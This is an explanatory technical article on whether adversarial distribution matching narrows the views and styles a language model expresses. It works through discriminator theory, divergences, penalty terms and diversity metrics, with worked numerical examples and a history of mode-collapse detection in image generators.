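# Does adversarial distribution matching narrow the range of views and styles a model expresses?

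## What adversarial imitation is and what narrowing means

Adversarial imitation trains a model to behave like a group of experts. A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the experts' answers from the trained model's, and its score rewards the trained model for answers that pass for an expert's. The method is also called adversarial distribution matching, because it fully succeeds only when the model's answers, taken together, have the same distribution as the experts'. Researchers first used the technique to generate images, and the generators often reproduced only part of the variety in their training data, a failure known as mode collapse. Language models now go through similar training, so the same failure might leave them with a narrower range of views and styles than the people they imitate.

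Adversarial imitation risks narrowing a model's range but does not always do so, and the evidence is much more about style than views. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write stories. When they rewarded it only for an automated judge's approval, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 percent of human stories. When they added a discriminator, the mix of tones stayed closer to that of human stories. In that experiment, the judge's reward caused the narrowing and the adversarial training reduced it. However, the older adversarial text generators that Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) compared in *Texygen* all repeated the same word sequences more than a conventionally trained model did. No published experiment on adversarial imitation appears to have measured whether the training preserves the experts' opinions,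 as distinct from their tone or plots.

### The training loop

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, Nguyen (2021) writes the probability of a text as the probability of its first word times the probability of each later word given the words before it. To generate text, a program draws a word from these conditional probabilities, appends it and draws again, so the same prompt can lead to many answers. A model might continue a story by having a girl take the bus to school or, much less often, a yacht. A model's "view" on a contested question is the share of its answers that take each position. Training changes these shares. The model being trained is usually called the policy.

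Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to give a higher probability to each successive word of demonstrations, which are example answers by people or a stronger model. If experts answer a question one way six times in ten, this training pushes the policy towards giving that answer six times in ten. However, the policy trains only on expert text, and in use it has to continue its own. A small error can then lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, and so to further errors. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give this compounding of errors as the reason behavioural cloning, the corresponding method for simulated agents, tends to need large amounts of data.

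In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. When a program or a fixed judge computes the score, for instance by running unit tests on code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Such a reward does not favor a mixture of answers, because the average score of a mixture can never exceed the score of its best answer. A policy can therefore get the highest average score by giving the top-scoring answer every time. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which limits this concentration to some extent.

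Adversarial imitation keeps the reinforcement learning and derives the reward from the demonstrations. One round of the loop has four steps:

1. The policy samples answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The discriminator gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration.
3. A reinforcement-learning update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so.
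4. The discriminator trains again, while the policy stays fixed, on a mixture of demonstrations and the policy's latest answers.

The process then repeats. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that detection gets harder for the discriminator as the policy improves, and reward gets harder for the policy to obtain as the discriminator improves.

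Retraining the discriminator matters most for variety. Suppose the policy writes mostly ominous endings because they score well. At the next retraining, the discriminator learns to treat an ominous ending as a sign of machine authorship, so the score for such endings falls. Damani and colleagues hope this effect will preserve variety, since a discriminator can exploit any feature that turns up "suspiciously often". A frozen discriminator, which is trained only once, can't make this correction, so the policy can settle on whatever scored best. Even with retraining, the policy may move from one overused ending to another and never recover the experts' mix.

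The loop goes back to *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues tested generative adversarial networks on images of handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects. They likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They proved that in an idealized setting the generator ends up reproducing the data distribution exactly, and that the discriminator can then do no better than give everything a score of one half. They also warned of a loss of variety they called "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long between discriminator updates may turn many different random inputs into the same output.

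Two years later Ho and Ermon applied the idea to behaviour instead of pictures. Their discriminator received pairs of a situation and an action, taken from nine simulated control tasks that ranged from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. On the humanoid task their method equalled the expert's score with every quantity of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 percent of it. The experts were programs that Ho and Ermon had trained on each task's true score, and they graded the imitators on the same score, so the tests measured competence and could not show whether imitation preserves a range of expert behaviours. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a later survey, lists difficulty with demonstrators who use different strategies as a key limitation of the method, and warns that the learned policy may average the strategies into behaviour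 that matches none of them. The survey classifies this as mode collapse, although blending two strategies is a different fault from dropping one.

The loop is harder to apply to text than to images. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradients, which indicate how each pixel should change. Choosing a word is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through, so the discriminator's score has to serve as a reward instead. This makes adversarial training of language models a form of reinforcement learning.

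In the version that Damani and colleagues built, the reward is the discriminator's score multiplied by 1 if the answer passes a correctness check and by 0 if it fails. A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks. The developers also decide which properties of an answer the discriminator receives, and these properties make up the feature space. For stories, Damani and colleagues used short machine-written descriptions of properties such as plot, style and tone. Anything left out of a description has no direct effect on the discriminator's score. If the task were writing essays and the descriptions left out which side an essay took, the policy could take the same side every time without losing reward.

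### Four meanings of narrowing

The claim that training has narrowed a model can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

- Within-prompt variety falls: someone puts the same prompt to the model a hundred times, and the answers differ less than they used to.
- Pooled variety falls: answers to a whole set of different prompts have more in common, as when stories on unrelated subjects all turn ominous.
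- A minority view disappears: some of the experts give an answer that the model no longer gives.
- Models converge: systems from different developers come to give the same answers as one another.

A program that always returns the same story for a given prompt, but uses a different genre for each prompt, has no within-prompt variety and plenty of pooled variety. The tone figures quoted above are shares across 200 stories, so they measure pooled variety and not how much two stories on the same prompt would differ. Convergence between models is a separate matter. Two models that both reproduce the full spread of expert opinion are alike, but neither is narrow. If one model always answers in favour and another always answers against, each is narrow even though they differ, and a person who consulted both would hear two sides.

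Losing a minority answer can improve a model, as when a tenth of the demonstrators make the same arithmetic mistake. The worry is about contested questions, where the minority may have good reasons for their answer.

A model can vary its style without varying its views, or the reverse. Asked whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, one model might answer yes in ten styles, such as a memo, a joke or a sermon. Another might set out ten positions, from outright rejection to a charge that rises with income, all in the same even tone and with the same opening phrase. The labels that Damani and colleagues used to measure variety describe style, including genre, amount of dialogue, tone and pacing. A model that varies its style could score well on them whether or not its views also vary.

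Mode collapse is also different from model collapse, though the two terms often appear in the same discussions. In mode collapse, a trained model concentrates on a few of the kinds of answer in its data. This can happen in a single training run on demonstrations written entirely by people. Model collapse happens when models degrade because they train on text that earlier models produced, typically over several generations. Rare material disappears first, since each generation trains on only a sample of the previous one's output. The two can combine when a developer uses a stronger model's answers as demonstrations. Those answers may already be narrower than human ones, and a student model that matched them perfectly would be just as narrow.

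### Measuring the range of answers

Suppose experts face a contested question with three possible answers, A, B and C, and 60 percent of them choose A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C. Entropy measures how evenly such shares are spread. To compute it, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the products and change the sign:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The exponential of the entropy, here about 2.5, is called the effective number. It is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy, and ecologists use it to compare the diversity of species in different habitats. Three answers with a third each have an effective number of 3, and a single answer has an effective number of 1. If a model gives A 98 percent of the time and B and C 1 percent each, all three answers still occur, but the effective number is about 1.1, so in practice the model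 has one answer.

Effective number measures how spread out the answers are, not which answers are common. Total variation distance compares the model's shares with the experts' directly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, which here is (0.38 + 0.29 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.38. This is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the shares to match. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

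| | A | B | C | Effective number | Distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Model that nearly always answers A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.1 | 0.38 |
| Model that has lost C | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Model with the shares of A and C swapped | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.5 | 0.50 |

The last two rows show why a single measure is not enough. The model with swapped shares is exactly as varied as the experts but misrepresents half of them. The model that has lost C is close to the experts by total variation distance, but it never expresses the view that one expert in ten holds. A model can even lose a view and still be more varied than the experts. If experts split 80/15/5 across three views, their effective number of views is about 1.8, while a model that splits its answers evenly between the two most common views has an effective number of 2.0.

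Damani and colleagues report both entropy and total variation distance, each averaged over fifteen features of style. Averaging can hide a large change in a single feature. A distance of 0.6 on one feature and 0 on the other fourteen gives a mean of 0.04. Both measures also depend on how the categories are chosen. If B and C are grouped together as "disagrees with A", neither measure can detect the loss of C.

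Detecting rare views also takes large samples. An answer that a model gives 10 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of not appearing in 20 independent samples. If the model gives it 1 percent of the time, the chance that it won't appear in 100 samples is more than a third. So a rare view's absence from a handful of answers is weak evidence that training removed it.

Much of the older work on text generators relies on a cruder measure, Self-BLEU, which Zhu and colleagues introduced to expose mode collapse. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a sentence's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference sentences. Self-BLEU scores each of a model's outputs with the others as references, then averages the results. A high value means the outputs share a lot of wording.

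Self-BLEU cannot detect a lost opinion. It doesn't use the experts' text, so it can't show which of their opinions the model leaves out. It also compares wording rather than meaning, so a model that expresses the same opinion in a hundred different wordings gets a good score. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the second problem with two sets of five replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies in one set all mean "not much", so they vary in form but not in content. The replies in the other set also vary in content, and include telling the person that they missed nearly everything and that they should not care.

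Tevet and Berant had crowd workers write sets of both kinds, then tested how well various measures could tell them apart. They did not test Self-BLEU, but a related count of distinct word sequences sorted 67 to 77 percent of the sets correctly, depending on the task, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Human ratings sorted 81 to 95 percent correctly.

Self-BLEU did even worse in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025), which tested whether it could identify the more varied of two sets of sentences about the same everyday concepts. On the main dataset, it matched the reference judgment only 48 to 53 percent of the time. The three-word and four-word variants matched the reference 64 to 74 percent of the time on fluent sentences but did worse than chance on nonsensical or scrambled ones, because scrambled sentences share few word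 sequences and so look diverse. The reference judgments came from a language model, GPT-4o, which matched human annotators in about 81 percent of cases, and the annotators agreed only moderately among themselves.

The measures that did better in that comparison use numerical representations of meaning. One of them, the Vendi Score, extends the effective number to items that are partly alike. It is the exponential of an entropy computed from the similarities between sentences, so five paraphrases count as little more than one sentence. With representations of meaning, it agreed with the reference judgment in 72 to 81 percent of cases on the main dataset. But because it is computed only from the model's output, a model with the shares of A and C swapped could score as well as the experts. A test for lost views therefore needs to sort both the model's answers and the experts' by what they assert,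 and compare the two.

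## What the mathematics predicts about variety

In theory, adversarial imitation preserves the experts' whole range of answers. If the discriminator is always optimal and the policy improves in small steps, training ends with the policy's distribution equal to the experts'. Narrowing happens because real training doesn't fully meet those conditions. The most dangerous departure is optimizing for too long against one version of the discriminator, which can remove nearly all variety. The discriminator's limited size probably matters less for views than one would expect from the theorems about it.

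### The best discriminator

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the share of expert answers that are y, and q(y) the share of the policy's answers that are y. The usual training objective for the discriminator adds the average of log D over expert answers to the average of log(1 − D) over the policy's answers, where D is the score. The answer y therefore contributes

p(y) log D(y) + q(y) log(1 − D(y))

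This is largest when p(y)/D(y) = q(y)/(1 − D(y)), so the best possible score is

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y))

The formula depends only on how often the experts and the policy give each answer, not on the answer's quality. Suppose the experts split 60/30/10 over answers A, B and C, and the policy splits 98/1/1. The best discriminator gives A a score of 0.38, B 0.97 and C 0.91. A scores lowest, even though most experts choose it, because the policy overuses it, while B and C score higher because the policy underuses them. When the policy's split matches the experts', every answer scores 0.5 and the policy can't gain by changing its mixture.

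Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only optimum. With the best discriminator in place, the policy's loss is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. They also proved that training converges to this point if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its best at every step, and q itself moves in small improving steps. Real training adjusts a network's parameters and changes q only indirectly, which breaks the convexity that the proof needs. Manisha and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey of the theory, add that the proof doesn't specify how much capacity is enough or how many rounds training takes, and that nobody can train a discriminator to its optimum in every round. So the method has the right optimum, but the proof gives little assurance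 that a real training run will reach it.

### Which mismatches each reward penalizes

A policy that misses the target can miss in different ways, and divergences rank the misses differently. Three of them matter here, with all logarithms natural:

- Forward KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the sum over answers of p log(p/q). It becomes infinite if the policy never gives an answer that some experts give, so minimizing it is mode-covering.
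- Reverse KL divergence is the sum of q log(q/p). It penalizes answers that experts rarely give much more than it penalizes omissions, so minimizing it is mode-seeking.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2, and averages the KL divergence from p to m with the one from q to m. It never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

Suppose experts split 60/30/10 across answers A, B and C, and a model that has lost answer C splits 60/40/0. Forward KL is then infinite, reverse KL is 0.12 and Jensen-Shannon is 0.04. Papers differ in how they use these names. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) uses "reverse KL" for what most others call forward KL.

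The reward formula determines which divergence the policy reduces. For the best discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals p/q, so a reward of log D − log(1 − D) equals log(p/q). Averaged over the policy's answers, this reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so a policy that increases it moves closer to the experts in reverse KL, as long as the discriminator is updated to match the changing policy. In the original game, the policy is trained to minimize log(1 − D), which reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the reward is D itself, as for correct answers in the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the policy reduces only one of the two terms in that divergence, the KL divergence from p to m.

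The choice matters only when the policy can't match the experts exactly. Suppose 49.5 percent of experts support a proposal, 49.5 percent oppose it and 1 percent favor a compromise. Suppose also that a model has only two settings. The narrow setting gives 98 percent of answers to one side and 1 percent each to the other side and the compromise. The flat setting gives each position a third.

| Divergence from the experts | Narrow (98/1/1) | Flat (a third each) | Prefers |
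|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.59 | 0.36 | Flat |
| Reverse KL | 0.63 | 0.91 | Narrow |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.19 | 0.11 | Flat |

The flat model, which represents both camps but offers the compromise about 33 times as often as the experts do, scores better under forward KL. The narrow model, which almost never expresses one camp's view, scores better under reverse KL. The original adversarial objective favors the flat model here, so it doesn't by itself explain mode collapse. The plain score is nearly the same for both, at 0.14 for the narrow model and 0.15 for the flat one.

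Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, concludes that the training procedure causes image generators to lose modes. Researchers had long suspected the divergence, but Goodfellow gives two reasons to doubt that explanation. First, generators trained with an adversarial version of forward KL still produced only a few modes. Second, reverse KL favors as many modes as the model can represent, whereas real generators often settled on fewer. The argument carries over to language models, which can easily represent a 49.5/1/49.5 split over three positions. All three divergences are zero when the model matches that split, so none of them favors dropping a position.

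*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing that reinforcement learning causes in reasoning models to reverse KL. It describes forward KL as the mode-covering alternative, but notes that it requires samples from the target distribution, which are normally unavailable. In imitation learning, the demonstrations are samples from the target, so ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them minimizes forward KL.

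### Optimizing against a discriminator that stands still

Suppose the experts split 60/30/10 among answers A, B and C, and the policy is already close, at 50/40/10. The best discriminator scores A at 0.55, B at 0.43 and C at 0.50. A small step towards higher scores makes A more common and B less common, which brings the policy closer to the experts. But if the discriminator stays frozen while the policy optimizes fully, the policy gives A every time, because A earns 0.55 and any mixture earns less on average. The policy then loses all its variety, even though it started close to the experts and the discriminator was optimal for that starting policy.

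Retraining the discriminator changes which answers the policy is rewarded for, but it doesn't restore the mixture. Against a policy that only answers A, the best discriminator scores A at 0.375 and B and C at 1. If the policy again optimizes fully, it moves all its probability to B or C. After a move to B, the next discriminator scores B at 0.23 and A and C at 1. The policy can cycle like this forever, giving only one answer at any moment.

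Goodfellow attributes the failure to the order of the two optimizations. The best policy reproduces the data if the discriminator responds fully to each policy, but if the policy responds fully to each discriminator, it puts all its probability on the single output with the highest score. Alternating updates don't clearly match either order, and in practice they often act like the second. In one demonstration with a ring of clusters, the generator produced one cluster at a time and moved on whenever the discriminator learned to reject it.

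Adversarial training sometimes has no equilibrium to settle into. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that when both networks have limited capacity, the game between them can resemble rock-paper-scissors, in which every fixed strategy loses to another. They prove that making the generator large enough restores an approximate equilibrium, but they do not prove that ordinary training would find it.

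Language models show the same cycling. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced RARO, a method in which one language model plays both the policy and a critic trained to pick out the expert's answer. Without a store of past answers for the critic to train on, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks. The store damps the cycling by keeping old answers in the discriminator's training data, but this also shifts the target. If half of the policy answers in that data come from an earlier all-A phase and half from a policy that now matches the experts perfectly, the combined shares are 80/15/5. A then scores 0.43 and the other two score 0.67, so the reward pushes a perfect policy away from A until the old answers lose their weight in training.

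Small steps avoid the overshoot, but they are slow to bring back an answer that has become rare. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived how the balance between two answers i and j changes when a simple policy follows the gradient of its average reward:

rate of change of log(q_i/q_j) = q_i a_i − q_j a_j

Here a is the advantage of an answer, its reward minus the policy's average reward. Each answer's update is scaled by its probability, so common answers get larger updates than rare ones. Sinha and colleagues argue that this makes collapse inevitable, even when all rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't support the claim about equal rewards, because every advantage is then zero and so is the drift. The drift is therefore also zero at the adversarial equilibrium, where all scores are one half, though random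 sampling can still disturb that equilibrium.

The probability multipliers do slow recovery. In the 98/1/1 policy, where the neglected answer B scores 0.97, the log ratio of B to A rises at a rate of about 0.017. Without the multipliers it would rise at 0.59, about 35 times as fast. Sampling is another obstacle. Cai and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt in each round, and an answer with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 85 percent of such groups. A high score for B has no effect in a group that contains no B. So although the discriminator's reward favors neglected answers, the policy may rarely receive it.

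### What a limited discriminator fails to detect

The ideal analysis allows the discriminator to be any function at all. A real one has a fixed number of parameters, n, and Arora and colleagues calculated how much variety it could fail to miss. They measured distance by the largest gap in average score that any discriminator of that size can open between two distributions. If the gap is at most a small number ε, the discriminator is nearly helpless. They proved that a distribution with only about

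n log n / ε²

different outputs can come within ε of the full target, up to a constant factor and some terms that depend on how smooth the networks are.

In the proof, the generator can produce only that many outputs, drawn at random from the target. Any one discriminator's average score over a large random sample is close to its average over the whole distribution. There are only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators with n parameters, so a sample of this size is large enough that none of them can tell it from the target. Showing the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because its size limits what it can distinguish.

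The result is less alarming for views than for images, where a generator of faces should produce practically endless variety. With a billion-parameter discriminator and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about two trillion outputs, before the unknown constant. The fooling distribution is also a random sample of the experts' answers, so a view held by 10 percent of experts appears in about 10 percent of the sample. A policy that produced only these texts would eventually repeat them, but it would still represent the experts' opinions in nearly the right proportions.

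The theorem shows that such a near-equilibrium exists, but Arora and Zhang (2017) acknowledge in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* that training might never reach it. They estimated the variety of images from GANs trained to generate faces by looking for near-duplicates among the outputs. In what they call a crude first test, variety grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, which fits the theory.

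Enlarging the discriminator lets it tell more distributions apart, but it may then respond to accidental features of the training examples. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) shows that if the set of possible discriminators is small enough, success on the training examples is guaranteed to carry over to the true distribution, however large the generator is. At the other extreme, Arora and colleagues proved that an unlimited discriminator can perfectly separate a bell-curve distribution from a finite sample drawn from it, because it can memorize the sample.

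The loss of a rare view is hard to detect, whatever the size of the discriminator. If a policy drops a view that 1 percent of experts hold and gives its share to other views, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01. The discriminator's average scores for expert and policy answers can then differ by at most 0.01. Shown one answer at a time, with even odds that it came from an expert, the discriminator would identify the source correctly at most 50.5 percent of the time. For a view that 10 percent of experts hold, the limit is 55 percent. Training noise can easily hide differences this small, so adversarial training protects minority views least, even though the ideal reward for expressing a lost view is high.

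### One demonstration per prompt

The analysis so far assumes that the discriminator has access to the experts' shares for each prompt. But most datasets contain only one demonstration per prompt, which isn't enough to tell whether another expert would have answered differently. Cai and colleagues, for instance, started from about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt to fit each one, so each prompt had only one expert poem.

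Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts about comparable policy questions, with one demonstration per prompt. Of the demonstrations, 600 take position A, 300 take B and 100 take C. One policy varies its answer to every prompt, taking A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A second policy always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but takes A on 600 prompts, B on 300 and C on 100, in no detectable pattern. The two policies have the same variety across the dataset, but the second has none within a prompt. A discriminator that has learned only the overall shares gives both the same scores.

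The discriminator can detect the second policy only by generalizing from one prompt to similar ones. If the policy took position A on every transport question while the demonstrations were mixed, a good discriminator would learn that A is overused on those questions and give A a lower score. With enough similar prompts and smooth generalization, this pressure applies to ever smaller groups of prompts and approximates a constraint on each one, though it is always less direct than the pressure on the overall mix.

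More discriminator capacity can even reduce variety, because a large enough discriminator can memorize the dataset. It would then give a high score to the one recorded answer for each prompt and a low score to everything else, and a policy that maximized this score would always produce the recorded answer. Variety in the answers to a single prompt therefore depends on the discriminator not memorizing the data, either because it can't or because it tends not to.

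One remedy from image generation, which Goodfellow recommends, is to show the discriminator a whole batch of outputs so that it can detect when they are too similar. For a language model, the batch would be several answers to the same prompt. The discriminator would then need several expert answers to that prompt for comparison, which a dataset with one demonstration per prompt lacks.

### Entropy and KL penalties

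The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is a KL penalty, which grows with the policy's KL divergence from that reference model. An entropy bonus pays the policy for spreading its answers out. The two are closely related, since an entropy bonus is a KL penalty whose reference gives every answer the same probability. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy for a fixed reward r has a closed form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

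best policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's share under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. In the earlier example, the policy gave the three answers shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the frozen discriminator scored them 0.55, 0.43 and 0.50. With that policy as the reference, the formula gives the following results.

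| Strength β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

At a penalty strength of 0.25, the policy almost exactly matches the experts' shares. This happens because, near one half, the score changes by about a quarter of log(p/q), so dividing by 0.25 recovers the correction the policy needs. A stronger penalty leaves the correction too small, and a weaker one makes it too large. At 0.01, the policy gives effectively one answer.

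The table helps reconcile papers that seem to contradict each other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with either kind of term, every answer keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends on a weak definition of collapse. In the table's last row, all three answers also have nonzero probability, yet the effective number of answers is about 1.02. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies the loss of alternative solution strategies in RLVR and argues that neither a reverse nor a forward KL penalty prevents it. For the reverse penalty it points to the same exponential formula, and it finds the forward penalty vulnerable to excessive rewards. Sinha and colleagues likewise say that the penalty opposes concentration without removing its source, and that it needs careful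 tuning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* cites earlier work in which entropy bonuses failed to prevent collapse once a policy had become confident in an inferior solution.

Even a well-tuned KL penalty preserves the reference model's range, which may differ from the experts' range. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept falling without the penalty. With a reasonably capable starting model, the penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. If the starting model is already narrow, the penalty keeps it narrow. For example, if the experts are split 60/30/10 across three options and the reference model is split 98/1/1, the best policy under a reverse-KL reward and a penalty of strength 1 is about 90/6/4.

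Entropy bonuses have the opposite effect, making the policy more varied than the experts. Wulfmeier and colleagues formulate adversarial imitation of text as minimizing a divergence from the experts minus a weighted entropy term. If the divergence is KL(q‖p) and the weight is 1, the best policy for the same experts is about 47/33/19, which makes answer C nearly twice as common as it is among the experts.

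### Adversarial training as maximum likelihood

Cai and colleagues view the KL penalty more favorably. In their derivation, adversarial training with this penalty maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is also the goal of supervised fine-tuning. Maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing forward KL, so the method should be mode-covering if the derivation holds in practice.

The argument starts from the closed form for the best policy. For any reward function r, the fully optimized policy has the log probability

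log π*(y) = log reference(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next step is to choose the reward so that π* gives the demonstrations the highest possible likelihood. Raising r for an answer makes that answer more likely but also raises Z, which makes every other answer less likely. After differentiation, the best direction for the reward is the average of its gradient over expert answers, minus the average over answers from π*, all divided by β. In other words, training should raise the reward of what experts write and lower the reward of what the policy writes, which is how a discriminator trains. If the reward can take any value for each answer, the update for answer A is proportional to p(A) − π*(A), and training comes to rest when the two shares are equal.

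Wulfmeier and colleagues found a related link for a non-adversarial imitation method. They rewrote its objective as maximum likelihood plus a regularizing term, and setting that term's weight to zero gives supervised fine-tuning.

The derivation by Cai and colleagues needs samples from π*, the policy that has fully optimized the current reward. Their algorithm uses samples from the current policy instead, on the assumption that the two are close. In the earlier example, suppose the policy is still at the reference shares of 50/40/10, with rewards of 0.55, 0.43 and 0.50 and a penalty of 0.1. The fully optimized policy would have shares of 73/18/9. That is too much A compared with the target share of 0.60, so the correct update lowers the reward for A, in proportion to 0.60 − 0.73 = −0.13. The current policy produces too little A, so the algorithm's update raises that reward, in proportion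 to 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10. The signs for B are also reversed. Until the policy catches up, each critic update pushes the rewards further in the wrong direction, and the policy later overshoots.

Fully optimizing the policy in every round would satisfy the assumption, but with a weak penalty it makes the result extremely sensitive to small errors in the reward. Cai and colleagues used a penalty coefficient of 0.001. Even in the task where the policy's reward had the least weight in the training loss, one ninth, the penalty's strength relative to that reward was only 0.009. At that strength, overestimating an answer's average reward by 0.02 would make it about nine times as common, relative to the others, as it should be. If the reference gives two answers equally often, the critic would have to hold their average rewards 0.006 apart to keep one exactly twice as common as the other. A trained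 critic is unlikely to be that precise. With so weak a penalty, stopping well short of full optimization probably preserves variety more than the penalty does, but it breaks the link to maximum likelihood.

The final version of RARO moves further from the derivation. Its critic compares an expert answer with a policy answer and picks one or calls a tie. If the critic judges only by origin, its best choice still depends on the ratio p/q for each answer, and it can still do no better than chance once the policy gives each answer as often as the experts do. But Cai and colleagues also describe the critic's task as choosing the better answer, with a tie for equal quality. A critic that judged quality would keep rewarding the most impressive answer however often the policy repeated it, so the policy would have much the same incentive to concentrate as it does under a fixed reward.

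## How lost variety was detected in image generators

Adversarially trained image generators often lost variety, and people who looked at their pictures rarely noticed. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers developed tests that detected the loss. How much variety a generator lost depended heavily on its networks and training set-up. On one benchmark with 1,000 known kinds of image, some adversarial generators produced 16 kinds and others produced all 1,000. The figures are therefore weak evidence about language models, but most of the tests can be adapted to text.

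### Why good samples hid the problem

Someone looking through a page of generated faces can judge whether each one is convincing, but can't easily tell which faces are missing. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out that losing modes can even make the samples look better, because the generator can then use all its capacity to draw the most common kinds of image, which also look the most typical.

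Metz and colleagues trained a generator on small photographs in four versions that differed only in how much they used a remedy called unrolling. The samples from all four looked equally good. For each of 1,280 training photographs, they then searched for the closest image that each version could produce. The version without unrolling produced the closest match of the four for less than 1 percent of the photographs, while the version with the most unrolling did so for 61 percent.

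The standard automatic scores were not much better at revealing lost variety. The Inception Score rises when an image classifier classifies each image with high confidence and the images cover many classes, but it doesn't penalize a generator for drawing the same dog every time it draws a dog. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, reduced the variety of BigGAN-deep, a leading generator of the time, by excluding unusual values of its random input. At the least varied setting, BigGAN-deep had an Inception Score of 339, compared with 332 for real photographs.

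Another common score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the averages and covariances of image features in generated and real pictures. It responds to lost variety, but it combines variety and quality in a single number. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) gives the example of a generator that draws sharp faces, all male. It could get the same FID as one that draws blurry faces of both genders.

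People and automated judges that rate a language model's answers one at a time have the same limitation, since they would give top marks to a model that gave the same excellent answer to a contested question every time. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, reviewed more than 24 quantitative measures for image generators and found no consensus on which was best.

### Data with known modes

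The simplest way to find missing modes is to build a dataset whose modes are known in advance, such as points in eight small clusters arranged in a ring. In the experiments by Metz and colleagues, a standard generator cycled from one cluster to the next. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) reported a milder failure with different networks. A standard generator reached an average of 6.3 of the eight clusters in the ring, and 17.3 of 25 clusters in a grid. On the ring, 98.2 percent of its points fell close to the center of a cluster, compared with 98.9 percent of real data points, so the generator was nearly perfect when judged one point at a time.

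Stacked MNIST applies the same idea to images. Each picture combines three handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in about 26,000 generated pictures, and the usual score is the number of combinations that appear at least once.

That count is generous, because a combination counts even if it appears only once, when an evenly spread generator would produce it about 26 times. Researchers therefore also report the KL divergence of the generator's shares from equal shares. This divergence equals ln 1000 minus the entropy, so it can be converted into an effective number:

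effective number = 1000 × e^(−KL)

In tests by Metz and colleagues, one standard generator produced 628 combinations with a divergence of 2.58. Its effective number of combinations was only about 76, so most of the 628 appeared rarely.

Results on Stacked MNIST also vary widely between set-ups. Standard DCGAN generators produced an average of 31 of the 1,000 combinations with a very small discriminator, 79 in a replication by Lin and colleagues, and 99 in the comparison introduced by *VEEGAN* (2017). Metz and colleagues report that reasonably large models covered all 1,000 without any remedy for lost variety. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing two methods on the same networks, but not for measuring how much variety adversarial training loses in general.

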